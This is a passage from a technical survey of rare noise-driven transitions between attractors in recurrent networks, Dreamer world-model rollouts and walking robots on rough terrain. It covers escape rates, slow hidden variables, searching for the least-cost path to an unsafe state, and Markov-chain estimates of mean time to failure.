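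These interventions are good evidence that the circuit causes the switches, but the runs lasted only 60 steps. In the two-state target model, about 4.6% of stays exceed 60 steps, so a set of runs that all stay trapped indicates a switching rate much lower than the target's. Runs this short cannot distinguish a rate of zero from one in 10,000 per step, a difference that would matter if the switch were a safety problem.

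### Self-induced stochastic resonance

Torre and colleagues compare this mechanism to self-induced stochastic resonance, which Muratov, Vanden-Eijnden and E (2005) described in *Self-induced stochastic resonance in excitable systems*. An excitable system stays at rest until a large enough push sends it on a long excursion, as when a neuron fires. The effect requires a fast variable, which jumps, and a slow one, which drifts between jumps.

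While the fast variable stays in one of two wells, the slow variable drifts and gradually lowers the barrier to the other well. The escape rate depends exponentially on the barrier height, so it is negligible for most of the drift and then rises steeply. The jump usually happens once the mean escape time at the current barrier has fallen to about the time the drift takes to change that barrier noticeably. After the jump, the slow variable reverses direction. The barrier to returning starts high and falls as the slow variable drifts back, so the process repeats.

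Here, each failed escape attempt leaves the system slightly closer to jumping, whereas in an ordinary escape every attempt has the same small chance of success. Random noise can therefore produce nearly regular jumps without the external periodic signal that classical stochastic resonance requires.

Muratov and colleagues found that this cycle can appear in a system that has no cycle without noise and is not close to developing one. DeVille, Vanden-Eijnden and Muratov (2005), in *Two distinct mechanisms of coherence in randomly perturbed dynamical systems*, distinguish this mechanism, self-induced stochastic resonance, from coherence resonance, another way for noise to create a rhythm. Coherence resonance occurs only when the noiseless system is about to develop a cycle, and it is fairly insensitive to the noise level. In self-induced stochastic resonance, the noise level and the ratio of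 the two time scales control the rhythm. Zhu and Nakao (2021), in *Stochastic periodic orbits in fast-slow systems with self-induced stochastic resonance*, analyse these orbits using the average speed at which noise carries the state toward the boundary.

The comparison with the trained networks is inexact. In the original theory the noise acts on the fast variable, but Torre and colleagues describe noise accumulating in the slow populations. They state in their introduction that the networks rely on the effect, but later claim only a resemblance, which fits the evidence better.

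### The clipped unit with a slow variable

The clipped unit can show the same effect if it has a slowly changing bias $a_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}(1.5\,x_t - a_t, -1, 1) + \sigma\xi_t .$$

Let $a$ rise by 0.0001 per step while $x$ is positive, fall at the same rate while $x$ is negative, and stop at $\pm0.4$. The boundary between the basins is now at $2a$ instead of 0. The attractor at $+1$ exists until $a$ reaches 0.5, so a noiseless unit that starts there never leaves. With noise, the earlier calculation of the escape rate gives

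$$k(a) \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{0.745\,(1-2a)}{\sigma}\right).$$

At $\sigma=0.15$, the mean escape time falls from 3.0 million steps at $a=0$ to about 430 at $a=0.215$. A unit that starts at $+1$ with $a=0$ has an even chance of jumping by about step 2,150, and 80% of the jumps happen roughly between steps 1,630 and 2,530. If the waits were exponential with the same median, that range would be 330 to 7,150. After the jump, $a$ has to fall from about 0.215 to about $-0.215$ before the unit is likely to return, so later stays last around 4,300 steps.

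Weaker noise lengthens the waits and changes their distribution. At $\sigma=0.03$, the unit almost always reaches the limit of $a=0.4$ without jumping. After that, the barrier stays fixed and the waits are exponentially distributed, with a mean of 3.0 million steps. In an earlier paper, *Noise-driven transition to quasi-deterministic limit cycle dynamics in excitable systems*, Muratov and colleagues also found that the regular cycle appears only at a critical noise amplitude.

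### Waiting times and the memoryless chain

A Markov chain of basins cannot describe the drifting unit, because the unit's state includes $a$ as well as its basin. At $\sigma=0.15$, the unit has a 0.07% chance of jumping in its first 500 steps. If it has not jumped by step 2,000, its chance of jumping in the next 500 steps is about 80%. A constant rate with the same mean wait would give 21% in both cases. A safety check based on that rate would greatly overestimate the risk of a jump early on and greatly underestimate it later.

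Adding the missing variable to the chain solves the problem. The chain's states can be pairs, such as "at $+1$ with $a$ between 0.20 and 0.21", or the jump probability can depend on the time since the last jump. This is easy for one known slow variable, but in a trained network someone has to find the variable first.

It is unclear how regularly the networks of Torre and colleagues switch. The waits between switches are memoryless in the target models, yet Torre and colleagues describe the networks' switching as quasi-periodic. Most of their measures of success cannot distinguish regular from irregular switching. For example, a sequence that switched exactly every 20 steps would have the same symbol frequencies, rate of change and one-step transition probabilities as the two-state target. The distance between whole sequences is more informative. The distance between the networks' sequences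 and the target's was close to that between two sets of sequences from the target itself, which suggests that the networks' waits are fairly irregular. Torre and colleagues do not report the distribution of waiting times, which would answer the question directly.

### Networks with a prescribed drift

Torre and colleagues trained networks on output sequences and then worked out the mechanism. In *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026) instead choose the mechanism first, as a drift and a noise strength, and then train a network to match both. One can call this approach drift-diffusion matching.

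They confine the activity $u$ of all the neurons to a flat surface of low dimension, $u = \Gamma y + b$, where $y$ has only a few components. On this surface the drift is

$$\hat f(y) = -y + W_s\tanh(\Gamma y + b) + I_s .$$

Apart from the term $-y$, this is an ordinary two-layer network, which can approximate any continuous function. We can therefore train $\hat f$ by comparing it directly with the desired drift, without simulating trajectories. The noise is correlated across neurons in a way that keeps the activity on the surface. This reduces the escape problem for rare jumps from 128 neurons to two variables, few enough to compute the quasipotential on a grid.

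Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues used the method to build networks that cycle through three, four or five wells in a chosen order. To the downhill drift $-\nabla V$, where $V$ is now the height of the landscape, they add a push $R$ along a closed curve through the wells:

$$R = \frac{\alpha}{\pi}\,e^{-\phi^2/2\xi^2}\,M\nabla\phi .$$

Here $\phi$ is the distance from the curve, $M$ is a quarter-turn rotation, $\alpha$ sets the speed, and $\xi$ sets the width of the band in which the push acts. Dividing by $\pi$, the long-run density of the downhill process, keeps the added push from changing that density, so a histogram of visited states cannot show the cycling.

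That factor also makes the push strongest on the passes between wells, where the density is lowest. The net number of laps per unit time is $\alpha$ times the effective width of the band, or about $2.5\,\alpha\xi$, regardless of barrier height. At weak noise, Kramers' formula applied to $V$ alone would predict almost no jumps, but the state would keep circulating. The exit-time theorem does not apply because it assumes the drift stays the same as the noise weakens, and $R$ changes with the noise through $\pi$.

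A process can visit wells in a fixed order and still have irregular timing. If the stays in three wells are independent and memoryless with equal means, a Markov chain with one-way jumps describes the process exactly, and the time for a full lap has a standard deviation of 58% of its mean. The study presents sample trajectories and fitted drifts but not switching rates, so it does not show whether the trained networks jump at the intended rate, which the reservoir experiments addressed.

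### Networks that store states

Some networks do have an attractor for every state they need to remember. Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2019), in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, studied echo state networks, a type of reservoir computer, that store two bits and change one of them when an input pulse arrives. They describe such a network as a graph, called an excitable network attractor, whose nodes are stable fixed points. An arrow from $p_i$ to $p_j$ has a threshold equal to the shortest distance from $p_i$ to the basin of $p_j$.

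The search for fixed points starts from points along a recorded trajectory and minimises $\frac12|F(x)-x|^2$, where $F$ is the noiseless map. To estimate the thresholds, Ceni and colleagues find the directions in which input pulses move the state near each fixed point. They then run the noiseless network from a grid of starting points along those directions. In a trained network of 500 neurons, the fixed points lay close to a plane, and the state spent most of its time there, but it left the plane during switches, which took place in a three-dimensional space. Keeping only the two directions with the most variation would therefore miss part of the path the state takes when it switches.

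The graph of one accurate network showed two extra stable fixed points. The network produced a brief run of wrong outputs when its state moved to one of them, an error that was not visible in the average training score. The graphs also helped to explain differences in noise tolerance. Of two networks with equally small training errors, one broke down at a noise level of 0.08 and the other at 0.14. The graph of the less tolerant network had two arrows that the task did not require, and the arrows leaving some of its states were more uneven.

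A threshold is a distance in state space, and if noise acts equally in every direction, half its square is the action of escaping in one kick. This is an upper limit on the barrier, because a path of several steps may need less action. For the original clipped unit, the limit is 0.5, nearly twice the true barrier of 0.278. At $\sigma=0.15$, using the limit as the barrier would multiply the estimated escape time by about 20,000. The thresholds can be used to rank connections and find unexpected ones, but predicting a rate requires the least action over paths of several steps.

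### Hopping between rhythms

A network's attractors can be cycles instead of fixed points. *Noise-activated barrier crossing in multiattractor dissipative neural networks* (Taylor, Chauhan and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit built from three electronic neurons that inhibit each other. The circuit has six stable rhythms: all three neurons fire together (one rhythm), two fire together and the third fires separately (three rhythms), or the neurons fire one after another in either order (two rhythms).

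Taylor and colleagues selected a rhythm by timing the input currents, let it settle and then added noise for 600 milliseconds, about 43 periods. The rhythm in which all three neurons fire together was stable up to a noise level of about 75 millivolts. Above this, most escapes led to a rhythm in which two neurons fire together, and from about 230 millivolts they led directly to one in which the neurons fire in turn. To the probability $P$ of leaving a rhythm within the 600 milliseconds, they fitted

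$$P = e^{-B/\sigma^2},$$

where $B$ is proportional to an activation energy. The energy for a rhythm with two neurons firing together was 17 times that for all three together.

At 100 millivolts, the share of runs still in the rhythm of all three neurons fell exponentially over the first 200 milliseconds, as expected with a constant escape rate. Firing can therefore be regular within an attractor even when jumps out of it are memoryless. The phase of the rhythm starts over every 14 milliseconds, so it does not build up over a long stay as the slow variable $a$ does.

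The activation energies rank the rhythms by stability, but they don't give rates directly. The fitted formula has no prefactor and describes the probability of escape within a fixed time window. A longer window would raise that probability at every noise level and so lower the fitted energy. Getting a rate would require fitting the number of escapes per unit of time, with a separate prefactor.

### What to find before predicting a jump rate

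To predict the jump rate of a trained network, an analyst needs to know its stable fixed points, its cycles, and the regions where the activity lingers only because of noise. Rollouts at the noise level of interest can reveal where the activity lingers, and repeating them without noise shows which of those regions are attractors of the noiseless map. For the networks of Torre and colleagues, this comparison would show why a search for separate basins fails.

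The next check is for slow memory inside each region. One can start many short rollouts from different points in the same region, let small disturbances die away and compare the probabilities of jumping soon afterwards. If the probabilities still differ, some slow variable affects the barrier and has to be included in the reduced model. When jumps are common enough to record, one can also check the spread of the waiting times. Exponential waiting times have a standard deviation equal to their mean, a ratio of 1, while the ratio for the first jump of the drifting unit at $\sigma=0.15$ is about 0.17. If the waiting times were exponential, the standard error of the ratio from 50 of them would be about 0.14, so the two cases would be easy to tell apart.

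The cheapest route out also depends on where the noise enters and which way the drift circulates, and a two-dimensional projection can hide both.

Finally, a study should measure the mean wait at several noise levels. For escape over a fixed barrier, a plot of its logarithm against $1/\sigma^2$ is nearly straight at weak noise. For the ReLU network without biases, the plot would be flat, and for the drifting unit it would bend where the slow variable starts to reach its limit before a jump. Strengthening the noise to make rare jumps observable can therefore mislead. Measurements of the drifting unit around $\sigma=0.15$ would show regular stays of a few thousand steps and would not reveal the exponentially distributed waits, averaging 3.0 million steps, at $\sigma=0.03$.

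## Dreamer's recurrent state-space model: attractors and jumps in imagined trajectories

Dreamer's RSSM is much harder to analyse than the networks discussed so far. Hafner and colleagues list DreamerV3 settings in which the recurrent part alone has between 1,024 and 12,288 units. A learned policy also reacts to the state at every step, and nobody designed the model to have particular attractors. The main evidence that it has attractors comes from *Biased Dreams*, in which Berger and colleagues examined where rollouts go when they start from unfamiliar states.

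### Rollouts that drift toward the familiar

Berger and colleagues trained Dreamer agents on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah-like robot run, a one-legged robot hop and a two-legged robot run. They trained five agents per task, each with a different random seed, and tested two versions of the random part $z_t$, one with 30 Gaussian variables and one with 32 categorical variables of 32 classes each. They also trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the model's next internal (latent) state. Disagreement among the five indicates that the training data contain little information about the current situation.

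For each agent, they generated 50-step rollouts from 1,000 starting points. From these rollouts, they picked the ten states with the least disagreement (familiar) and the ten with the most (unfamiliar). They then ran ten new rollouts from each, with the policy reacting to the predicted states and no images to correct them. To measure the error, they decoded the robot's body position from the latent state and compared it with the position in a simulator that executed the same actions.

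Rollouts from unfamiliar states moved toward the main paths of familiar motion. Disagreement started high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar starts, while the error in body position kept growing. The model also consistently predicted higher rewards than the simulator returned for the same actions. Both versions of $z_t$ behaved similarly. In a related running task, a model that predicts joint positions and velocities directly became unstable from unfamiliar starts, and its disagreement stayed high.

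The evidence for attraction is two-dimensional projections of a state that has 230 components in the Gaussian version. The projections come from the best run for each task. Berger and colleagues call these results "observations rather than definitive findings". Fifty steps are too few to distinguish an attractor from a region that the state leaves slowly. A good running policy should also bring a stumbling robot back to its gait, so convergence to a gait is an error only if the real robot would have done something else.

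The measured errors are better evidence, but some of the position error and missing reward may come from the way the actions were executed. The policy chose them for the imagined body, and the simulator executed them without feedback. In an unstable task such as hopping, a small difference in position soon makes the remaining actions unsuitable, even if the model is very good. Running the same policy in the simulator with feedback and comparing average rewards would show how much does. We should also expect disagreement to fall somewhat, because Berger and colleagues picked the ten most extreme states from about 100,000 candidates per agent. It is more worrying that disagreement stayed low while the error grew.

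This differs from the usual picture of compounding error. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) assumes that the one-step error is at most $\epsilon$ and that the learned map stretches distances by at most a factor $L$. The error after $H$ steps is then at most $\epsilon(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1})$, which grows geometrically if $L>1$. For the clipped unit, $L$ is 1.5. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the bound after 15 steps is 8.7, more than four times the distance between the attractors. The actual error near an attractor stays around 0.01 because the flat part of the clip function erases earlier errors. If the model ends up in the wrong basin, the error is about 2. The bound is the same in both cases. Assuming $L<1$ would not solve this, because a map that shrinks all distances has only one fixed point and so cannot have both attractors.

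### How a false attractor hides an accident

Suppose a world model has learned the clipped unit perfectly, with $w=1.5$ and $\sigma=0.15$. A constant push of $-0.6$ per step, absent from training, then acts on the real unit and removes its attractor at $+1$. Without noise, a real unit that starts at $+1$ moves through 0.9, 0.75, 0.53, 0.19 and −0.32, and reaches $-1$ at the sixth step. The model still predicts that the unit will stay near $+1$ for 3.0 million steps on average.

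More rollouts or a more accurate calculation of the escape rate would not reveal this mistake, because $3.4\times10^{-7}$ per step is the correct rate for the learned model and the error is in the model itself. An ensemble trained on the same data would probably make similar predictions. Nearly all of the model's rollouts would stay safe, so they would satisfy a shield that requires 99% of them to do so.

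In an RSSM, ensemble disagreement may be high at the start of a rollout and fall once the state drifts to a familiar region. A safety check should therefore use the highest disagreement along the rollout, or the disagreement in its first few steps. Averaging over 50 steps would dilute the early disagreement, and the final value might not reflect it at all.

False predictions also occur in image-based games. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained DreamerV3 and four other agents, froze their world models and ran them for 512 steps. In the DreamerV3 model, the ball disappeared. If the ball never returned, the model would have an attractor that the real game lacks, in which nobody can lose a point. The published seven-frame sequence is too short to show whether the ball returned.

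Lu and colleagues also trained a new policy entirely inside the frozen DreamerV3 model. It scored −20.9 in the real game, where the worst possible score is −21. The original agent scored −5.5. This comparison used one training run per agent, but the new policies also did worse in 23 of 26 Atari games. One explanation they suggest is that the original agents keep updating their models with fresh data, so the models only need to be accurate near the current policy. Freezing the model during training made DreamerV3 worse, which supports this explanation, but it did not make one of the other agents worse.

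The policy also affects which errors appear. Rollouts looked consistent under the agents' original policies, but an independently trained controller exposed the failures. Attractors and escape rates therefore depend on both the model and the policy, and need to be recalculated when the policy changes. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced a fourth version of Dreamer, citing the inability of earlier world models to predict object interactions accurately in complex environments.

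### Searching for the cheapest jump

Nobody appears to have published an escape rate for a trained RSSM. The closest work addresses other questions. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* applies Kramers' escape problem to text generation, where the well is a loop of repeated text and escape is desirable. *Escaping Latent Traps by Remembering* (2026) studies planning agents that keep returning to similar latent states. Its method makes the planner avoid states it remembers visiting. This roughly halved the median rate of such returns, but that rate does not give the probability of leaving a region.

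The methods from the earlier sections suggest a way to calculate a rate. The first step is to fix the policy and make it deterministic, for example by always taking the most likely action. The second is to find the attractors of the noiseless map, including cycles such as a gait, by running it for much longer than 50 steps.

The calculation also needs an unsafe set. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) adds a failure classifier to a Dreamer model with Gaussian latents. The classifier uses the latent state to estimate whether the situation is a failure, so the unsafe set can be the states whose score $g(s)$ exceeds a threshold $c$.

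To find the most likely path to this set, write each Gaussian draw as

$$z_t = \mu(h_t) + \sigma(h_t)\,u_t ,$$

where $u_t$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers and the multiplication is component by component. Given the starting state, the numbers $u_1,\dots,u_n$ determine the whole rollout. The search minimises

$$C = \frac12\sum_{t=1}^{n}|u_t|^2 \qquad \text{subject to } g(s_n)\ge c .$$

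This quantity, $C$, is the discrete action divided by the noise variance. It is measured in nats (natural-log units), so a path's probability density is $e^{-C}$ times that of the path with $u=0$.

Gradient descent can adjust the $u_t$ because every operation in the rollout is differentiable. *Dream to Control* (2019), which introduced the first Dreamer, sends gradients backward through imagined rollouts to improve the policy. Here the gradients change only the noise. A penalty for not reaching the unsafe set, with a weight that increases during the search, can enforce the constraint. One should decode the resulting states into images and look at them, since gradient descent may find a state that the classifier wrongly labels unsafe instead of a real accident.

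*Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) is a precedent for searching over noise. It looks for failures in the noise space of a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns simple noise into realistic samples. A simple sampling distribution can cover separate failure regions more closely in that space. An RSSM is not invertible, but the search described here only needs to run the model forward and differentiate it.

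The minimum cost for the clipped unit to reach the boundary within a limited number of steps at $\sigma=0.15$ is as follows.

| Steps allowed | Least cost in nats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2 |
| 2 | 15.4 |
| 3 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 12.6 |
| 15 | 12.3 |

Fifteen steps are enough for this unit, though a slower system would need more. At 15 steps, the vector of noise values has length $\sqrt{2C}=4.97$. The noise sequences that lead to a jump are almost exactly those beyond a flat surface at this distance from the origin. Their total probability is $\Phi(-4.97)=3.4\times10^{-7}$, the escape rate found earlier.

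However, gradient descent would probably miss this path. If the search starts from $u=0$, the early kicks land on the flat part of the clip function and have zero gradient, so the search changes only the last kick and settles on a local minimum, the single 22.2-nat jump. Smooth networks have a milder version of this problem, because strong attraction makes the gradients of early noise very small. Starting the search from many large random kicks should help.

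Even the right path gives only part of the transition rate. In a trained network, the boundary between safe and unsafe noise sequences may be curved, and there may be several separate unsafe regions. Sampling around each path can provide the missing factor. Continuing each path with fresh noise from where it crosses the basin boundary is also worthwhile, because Zonca and Holcman found that trajectories can cross and return.

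### Noise that is neither small nor constant

In an RSSM, noise enters only through $z_t$, so a search over values of $h_t$ could return changes that no random draw can produce. Searching over $u_t$ avoids this. The strength of the noise is a bigger problem. With 30 Gaussian variables per step and 15 steps, a rollout contains 450 random numbers and $C$ averages 225 nats, so an ordinary rollout is far from the noiseless path that the search uses as its starting point.

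As an extreme case, suppose a rollout becomes unsafe whenever half the squared norm of its standardized noise exceeds 225. An estimate based only on the most likely unsafe path gives a probability of about $e^{-225}$, or $10^{-98}$, but nearly half of all rollouts are unsafe. Real models are unlikely to behave like this, since an accident usually depends on a few directions of the noise, but the example shows why estimates based on the most likely path should be checked against sampling. One check is to repeat the earlier test of the mean waiting time at several noise levels, multiplying $\sigma(h_t)$ by factors below and above one.

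The noise strength also varies with the state. Doubling $\sigma$ reduces the penalty for a given change in $z_t$ by a factor of four, so the path with the lowest total penalty may detour through states where the model predicts a wide range of outcomes. These states may well have little training data, which is where the learned $\sigma$ is least reliable.

Training may leave errors in $\sigma$ even where data are plentiful. In DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues switch off the penalty on the divergence between $p$ and $q$ when that divergence is below 1 nat. If a model with 30 Gaussian variables were trained this way and its means were exactly right but every $\sigma$ were 20% too large, the divergence would be 0.89 nats, and the penalty would not correct the error. For the clipped unit, an error of this size makes jumps about 50 times as frequent.

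### Fifteen steps at a time

Dreamer's imagined trajectories are far shorter than a mean escape time of millions of steps. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* gives an imagination horizon of 15 steps. Hafner and colleagues give 16 in the text of the DreamerV3 paper and 15 in its list of settings, probably because 15 steps connect 16 states.

Each imagined trajectory starts from a state inferred from recorded data, so the risk depends on the probability of reaching the unsafe set within 15 steps of these starting states. A few dangerous starting states can account for most of that probability. A clipped unit that starts at $+1$ has about a $3.9\times10^{-6}$ chance of being across the boundary at step 15, while a unit that starts at 0.2 has about a 7% chance of ending up at the other attractor. If one recorded state in 10,000 is at 0.2 and the rest are at $+1$, the starts at 0.2 produce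 more jumps than all the others combined.

Rare jumps occur during training because there are so many rollouts. DreamerV3 trains on batches of 16 sequences with 64 steps each. If each of these 1,024 states starts one imagined trajectory, the roughly 1.5 million updates used to train on an Atari game produce about 1.5 billion trajectories. Even with a jump probability of $3.9\times10^{-6}$ per trajectory, about 6,000 would contain a jump. The policy therefore learns from rare jumps, but at the frequency they have in the model, whether or not that frequency is correct.

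### Categorical latents

With categorical variables, the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its draws, so the natural cost is a sum of negative log-probabilities. This sum is large even for an ordinary path. Suppose there are 32 variables over 15 steps, and the most likely class always has a probability of 0.9. The most likely path then has a probability of about $10^{-22}$, or a cost of 51 nats, although nothing unusual happens along it. It is better to measure the extra cost relative to the most likely class:

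$$C = \sum_t\sum_i \ln\frac{\max_k p_i(k\mid h_t)}{p_i(z_{t,i}\mid h_t)} .$$

Here $p_i(k\mid h_t)$ is the probability that variable $i$ takes class $k$. The cost is zero if every variable takes its most likely class, just as it was zero for Gaussian noise when $u=0$.

DreamerV3's 1% uniform mixture limits how improbable any class can be. With 32 classes, each has a probability of at least $0.01/32\approx0.0003$, so sampling any chosen class for one variable has a negative log-probability of at most 8.1 nats. The number of classes depends on the size of the model. The limit is 7.4 nats in the smallest version, which has 16 classes, 8.8 in the default version, which has 64, and 9.2 in the largest, which has 96.

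The mixture also sets a minimum jump rate. If one particular class in one variable were enough to push the model out of a safe basin, a model with 32 classes would jump at least once every 3,200 steps on average, however safe the real environment is. A 15-step rollout would then have at least about a 0.5% chance of containing a jump. If the jump required two particular classes in the same step, the mean escape time would be at most about 10 million steps.

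A single wrong class is probably not enough to cause a jump between attractors in most cases. With 32 variables, 27% of steps include at least one draw from the uniform part of the mixture, and a 15-step rollout has about five such draws. The encoder's distribution contains the same mixture, so the model encounters these draws throughout training and can learn to tolerate them. The categorical models of Berger and colleagues leave out most other DreamerV3 changes, so these limits may not apply to them.

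The search is harder because choosing a class is a discrete step, and gradients cannot pass through it. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* uses straight-through gradients, which treat the sampled class as if it were its probability when calculating derivatives. These gradients are biased, so they may help identify which classes to change, but each change must be tested with a new rollout.

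For short rollouts, one can test every change to a single variable at a single step. With 32 variables, 31 alternative classes and 15 steps, there are 14,880 such changes. The version of Dreamer in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* runs 2,500 trajectories in parallel on one graphics processor, so testing every change takes six batches. Testing all pairs of changes would take 110 million rollouts, or about 44,000 batches, so a search for longer combinations should start with the single changes that move the state closest to the unsafe set.

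### Escapes and forks

Two rollouts from the same state can end differently without either escaping from an attractor. Oh uses the example of a photograph of a diver in mid-air, where the pool is outside the picture but an observer infers that it is there. If a world model gives a 1% probability to the pool being empty, its first few draws of $z_t$ determine whether it is, and the diver gets hurt in 1% of rollouts. This is a fork, in which sampling settles a fact that the model could not observe. An escape would instead require an unlikely run of noise to carry the state across a barrier.

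The risk of an escape grows with the length of the rollout, while a fork at the start adds the same risk at any length. Suppose that 1% of rollouts take the unsafe branch of a fork at the start, and each of the others has a one-in-10,000 chance per step of escaping to an unsafe state. The total risk is about 1.1% after 15 steps and 10.4% after 1,000. Treating every unsafe outcome in the 15-step rollouts as an escape would give an escape rate almost eight times too high and a predicted risk of 53% after 1,000 steps.

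Timing helps distinguish a fork from escapes. A fork produces accidents soon after the start or after a particular event, while escapes continue at a constant rate. A more direct test is to give the model an additional image that shows whether the pool is empty, which removes the fork but leaves an escape rate unchanged. For the same reason, an agent can often avoid the risk from a fork by looking before it acts.

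A fork also requires the recurrent part $h_t$ to retain the result of the first draw. Otherwise the model draws the outcome again at every step, and the pool could fill and empty several times in one rollout, which would look like very frequent jumping between attractors.

Some forks in imagined trajectories depend on future choices rather than hidden facts. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (Wong, 2026) uses a game of tag in which a nearby predator switches at random between chasing the agent and trying to intercept it. A single Gaussian has only one peak, so a model with Gaussian latents may predict an average of the two movements, which never happens in the game. In Wong's recordings, the standard agent tended to freeze briefly when the predator changed strategy.

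### Changing the model's design

Wong's remedy is to follow several imagined states (particles) at once, so that different particles can represent different branches. With two particles, the agent's average score was −8.79, compared with −9.21 for the standard agent (zero is perfect). The gain was small, about half the standard deviation between training runs, and there were only five runs of each agent.

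The results were much worse for the full versions, which pruned imagined branches using the predicted value of each state plus a bonus for ensemble disagreement. Their average scores were −26.84 and −53.78. Wong suspects that the value estimates were too optimistic about unrealistic branches, since a rollout has no observations to correct them. The ensemble helped little because its members soon made nearly identical predictions. Pruning by predicted value is also a problem for safety analysis because it tends to discard the branches that contain accidents. Two particles may be enough to represent a fork with two likely branches, but they will almost never include a jump with a probability of one in 100,000.

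Another option is to change the noiseless map. *Koopman Dreamer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces DreamerV3's recurrent update with a mainly linear one. The new update groups the components of the deterministic state into pairs. At each step, it rotates each pair by a learned angle and scales it by a learned factor with a fixed upper limit. After 15 steps, a disturbance shrinks to 21% of its original size if the factor is 0.9, and to 86% if it is 0.99. Other terms add the effects of the action and the random state.

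In simulation, this model outperformed DreamerV3 on eight of nine control tasks and raised a drone's navigation success rate from 53.8% to 73.8%. The strongest shrinkage was not always best, because it erases useful memory along with errors.

False attractors can exist even when the scaling factors are limited. The linear part alone has only one fixed point, but in a rollout the policy's action depends on the current state and changes the next one, and the distribution of the random part also depends on the state. These nonlinear feedbacks can create additional attractors. To exclude them, one would have to show that the complete map, including the policy, shrinks all distances. Such a model would have no second basin to jump into, but it also could not represent a robot that can either keep walking or stay on the floor after a fall.

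## A walking robot on rough ground: escape times from a finite-state model

A walking robot has two attractors, walking and lying on the floor, and rough ground supplies the noise. *Metastable Walking Machines* (Byl and Tedrake, 2009) analyses walking in this way, using a method from their 2008 conference paper, *Metastable Walking on Stochastically Rough Terrain*. In their models, the slope of the ground changes at random with every footstep. If the slopes follow a Gaussian distribution, every robot is certain to fall eventually, so classifying gaits as stable or unstable would not distinguish a robot that takes 20 steps before falling from one that takes 180,000. Byl and Tedrake therefore proposed measuring stability by the mean first-passage time, which is the average number of steps before a fall.

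The calculation models the robot as a Markov chain and does not assume weak noise. Each state of the chain is a small region of the state space, rather than a whole basin as in Freidlin–Wentzell theory.

### From footsteps to a matrix

The simplest walker in the study is the rimless wheel, a set of eight spokes that rolls downhill and loses energy whenever a spoke hits the ground. Byl and Tedrake look at it once per step, when the supporting spoke is vertical. At that moment, a single number, the angular velocity $\omega$, describes its state. On a constant slope of 8° the wheel settles at 1.21 radians per second. On rough ground the next velocity also depends on a random slope $\gamma_n$:

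$$\omega_{n+1} = f(\omega_n, \gamma_n).$$

The wheel has failed if it stalls before the next spoke becomes vertical.

To turn this map into a matrix, Byl and Tedrake choose a mesh of 250 velocities and add one state for failure. For each velocity, they calculate the next velocity on each of 601 slopes. The result usually lies between two mesh points, so they split its probability between the two, giving more to the nearer one. They then weight each slope by its probability and add up the results to get $T_{ij}$, the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ in one step. The failure state is absorbing, meaning the chain never leaves it. This is appropriate even for a robot that can get up again, because the calculation stops at the first fall.

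Let $\hat T$ be the matrix without the row and column of the failed state, and let $m_i$ be the average number of steps to failure from state $i$. The walker takes one step and then, if it is still upright, has the average remaining time of its new state:

$$m_i = 1 + \sum_j \hat T_{ij}\,m_j, \qquad\text{or}\qquad (I-\hat T)\,m = \mathbf 1 ,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. This is a finite version of the integral equation that Talkner and colleagues used for one-dimensional maps, and any linear-algebra program can solve it.

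### A walker with three states

*First Passage Value* (Saglam and Byl, 2018) illustrates the calculation with a coin that lands heads 1% of the time and a game that ends after two heads in a row. The same transition matrix can describe a robot that is steady, stumbling or fallen. A steady robot stumbles on 1% of its steps. A stumbling robot recovers 99% of the time and otherwise falls.

| From | To steady | To stumbling | To fallen |
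|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Stumbling | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Fallen | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two equations are $m_1 = 1 + 0.99\,m_1 + 0.01\,m_2$ for the steady state and $m_2 = 1 + 0.99\,m_1$ for the stumbling one. The first simplifies to $m_1 = 100 + m_2$, and substituting this into the second gives $m_2 = 10{,}000$ and $m_1 = 10{,}100$. A stumbling robot is much more likely to fall at its next step, but its average time to a fall is only 1% shorter because it nearly always recovers.

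### Why one eigenvalue gives the waiting time

A mesh with thousands of states has thousands of values $m_i$, but a single number often summarises them. Since $\hat T$ has no negative entries, its largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ is real and has a left eigenvector $\phi$ without negative entries. Scaled so that its entries sum to one, $\phi$ is a probability distribution over the upright states, with

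$$\phi\,\hat T = \lambda\,\phi .$$

Suppose the walker's state has this distribution. After one step, the probabilities of the upright states are $\lambda\phi$, which sum to $\lambda$. The walker has therefore fallen with probability $1-\lambda$, and if it hasn't, its state has the distribution $\phi$ again. The chance of falling is the same at every step, so the chance of falling at exactly step $n$ is $\lambda^{n-1}(1-\lambda)$, and the mean is

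$$M = \sum_{n=1}^\infty n\,\lambda^{n-1}(1-\lambda) = \frac{1}{1-\lambda}.$$

Byl and Tedrake call $\phi$ the metastable distribution. It describes where the walker is likely to be if it has walked for a long time without falling. In the full matrix $T$, the failed state contributes an eigenvalue of exactly 1, so $\lambda$ is the second-largest eigenvalue.

For the three-state robot, $\phi$ is 99.01% steady and 0.99% stumbling. One in 100 stumbles ends in a fall, so the chance of falling is 0.0099% per step. The eigenvalue is $1-0.000099$, and $M$ is about 10,099 steps.

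A walker that starts with some other distribution approaches $\phi$ at a rate set by the next eigenvalue, $\lambda_3$. For the rimless wheel, with a standard deviation of 1.5° in the slope, $\lambda$ is 0.999998446 and $\lambda_3$ is 0.50. The effect of the wheel's starting velocity falls by about half at each step, but the wheel takes about 644,000 steps to fail, so $M$ is accurate for almost any start. Saglam and Byl propose the ratio $(1-\lambda)/(1-|\lambda_3|)$ as a check. If it is close to one, the walker may fall before the effect of its starting state fades, and the separate values $m_i$ are more informative than $M$.

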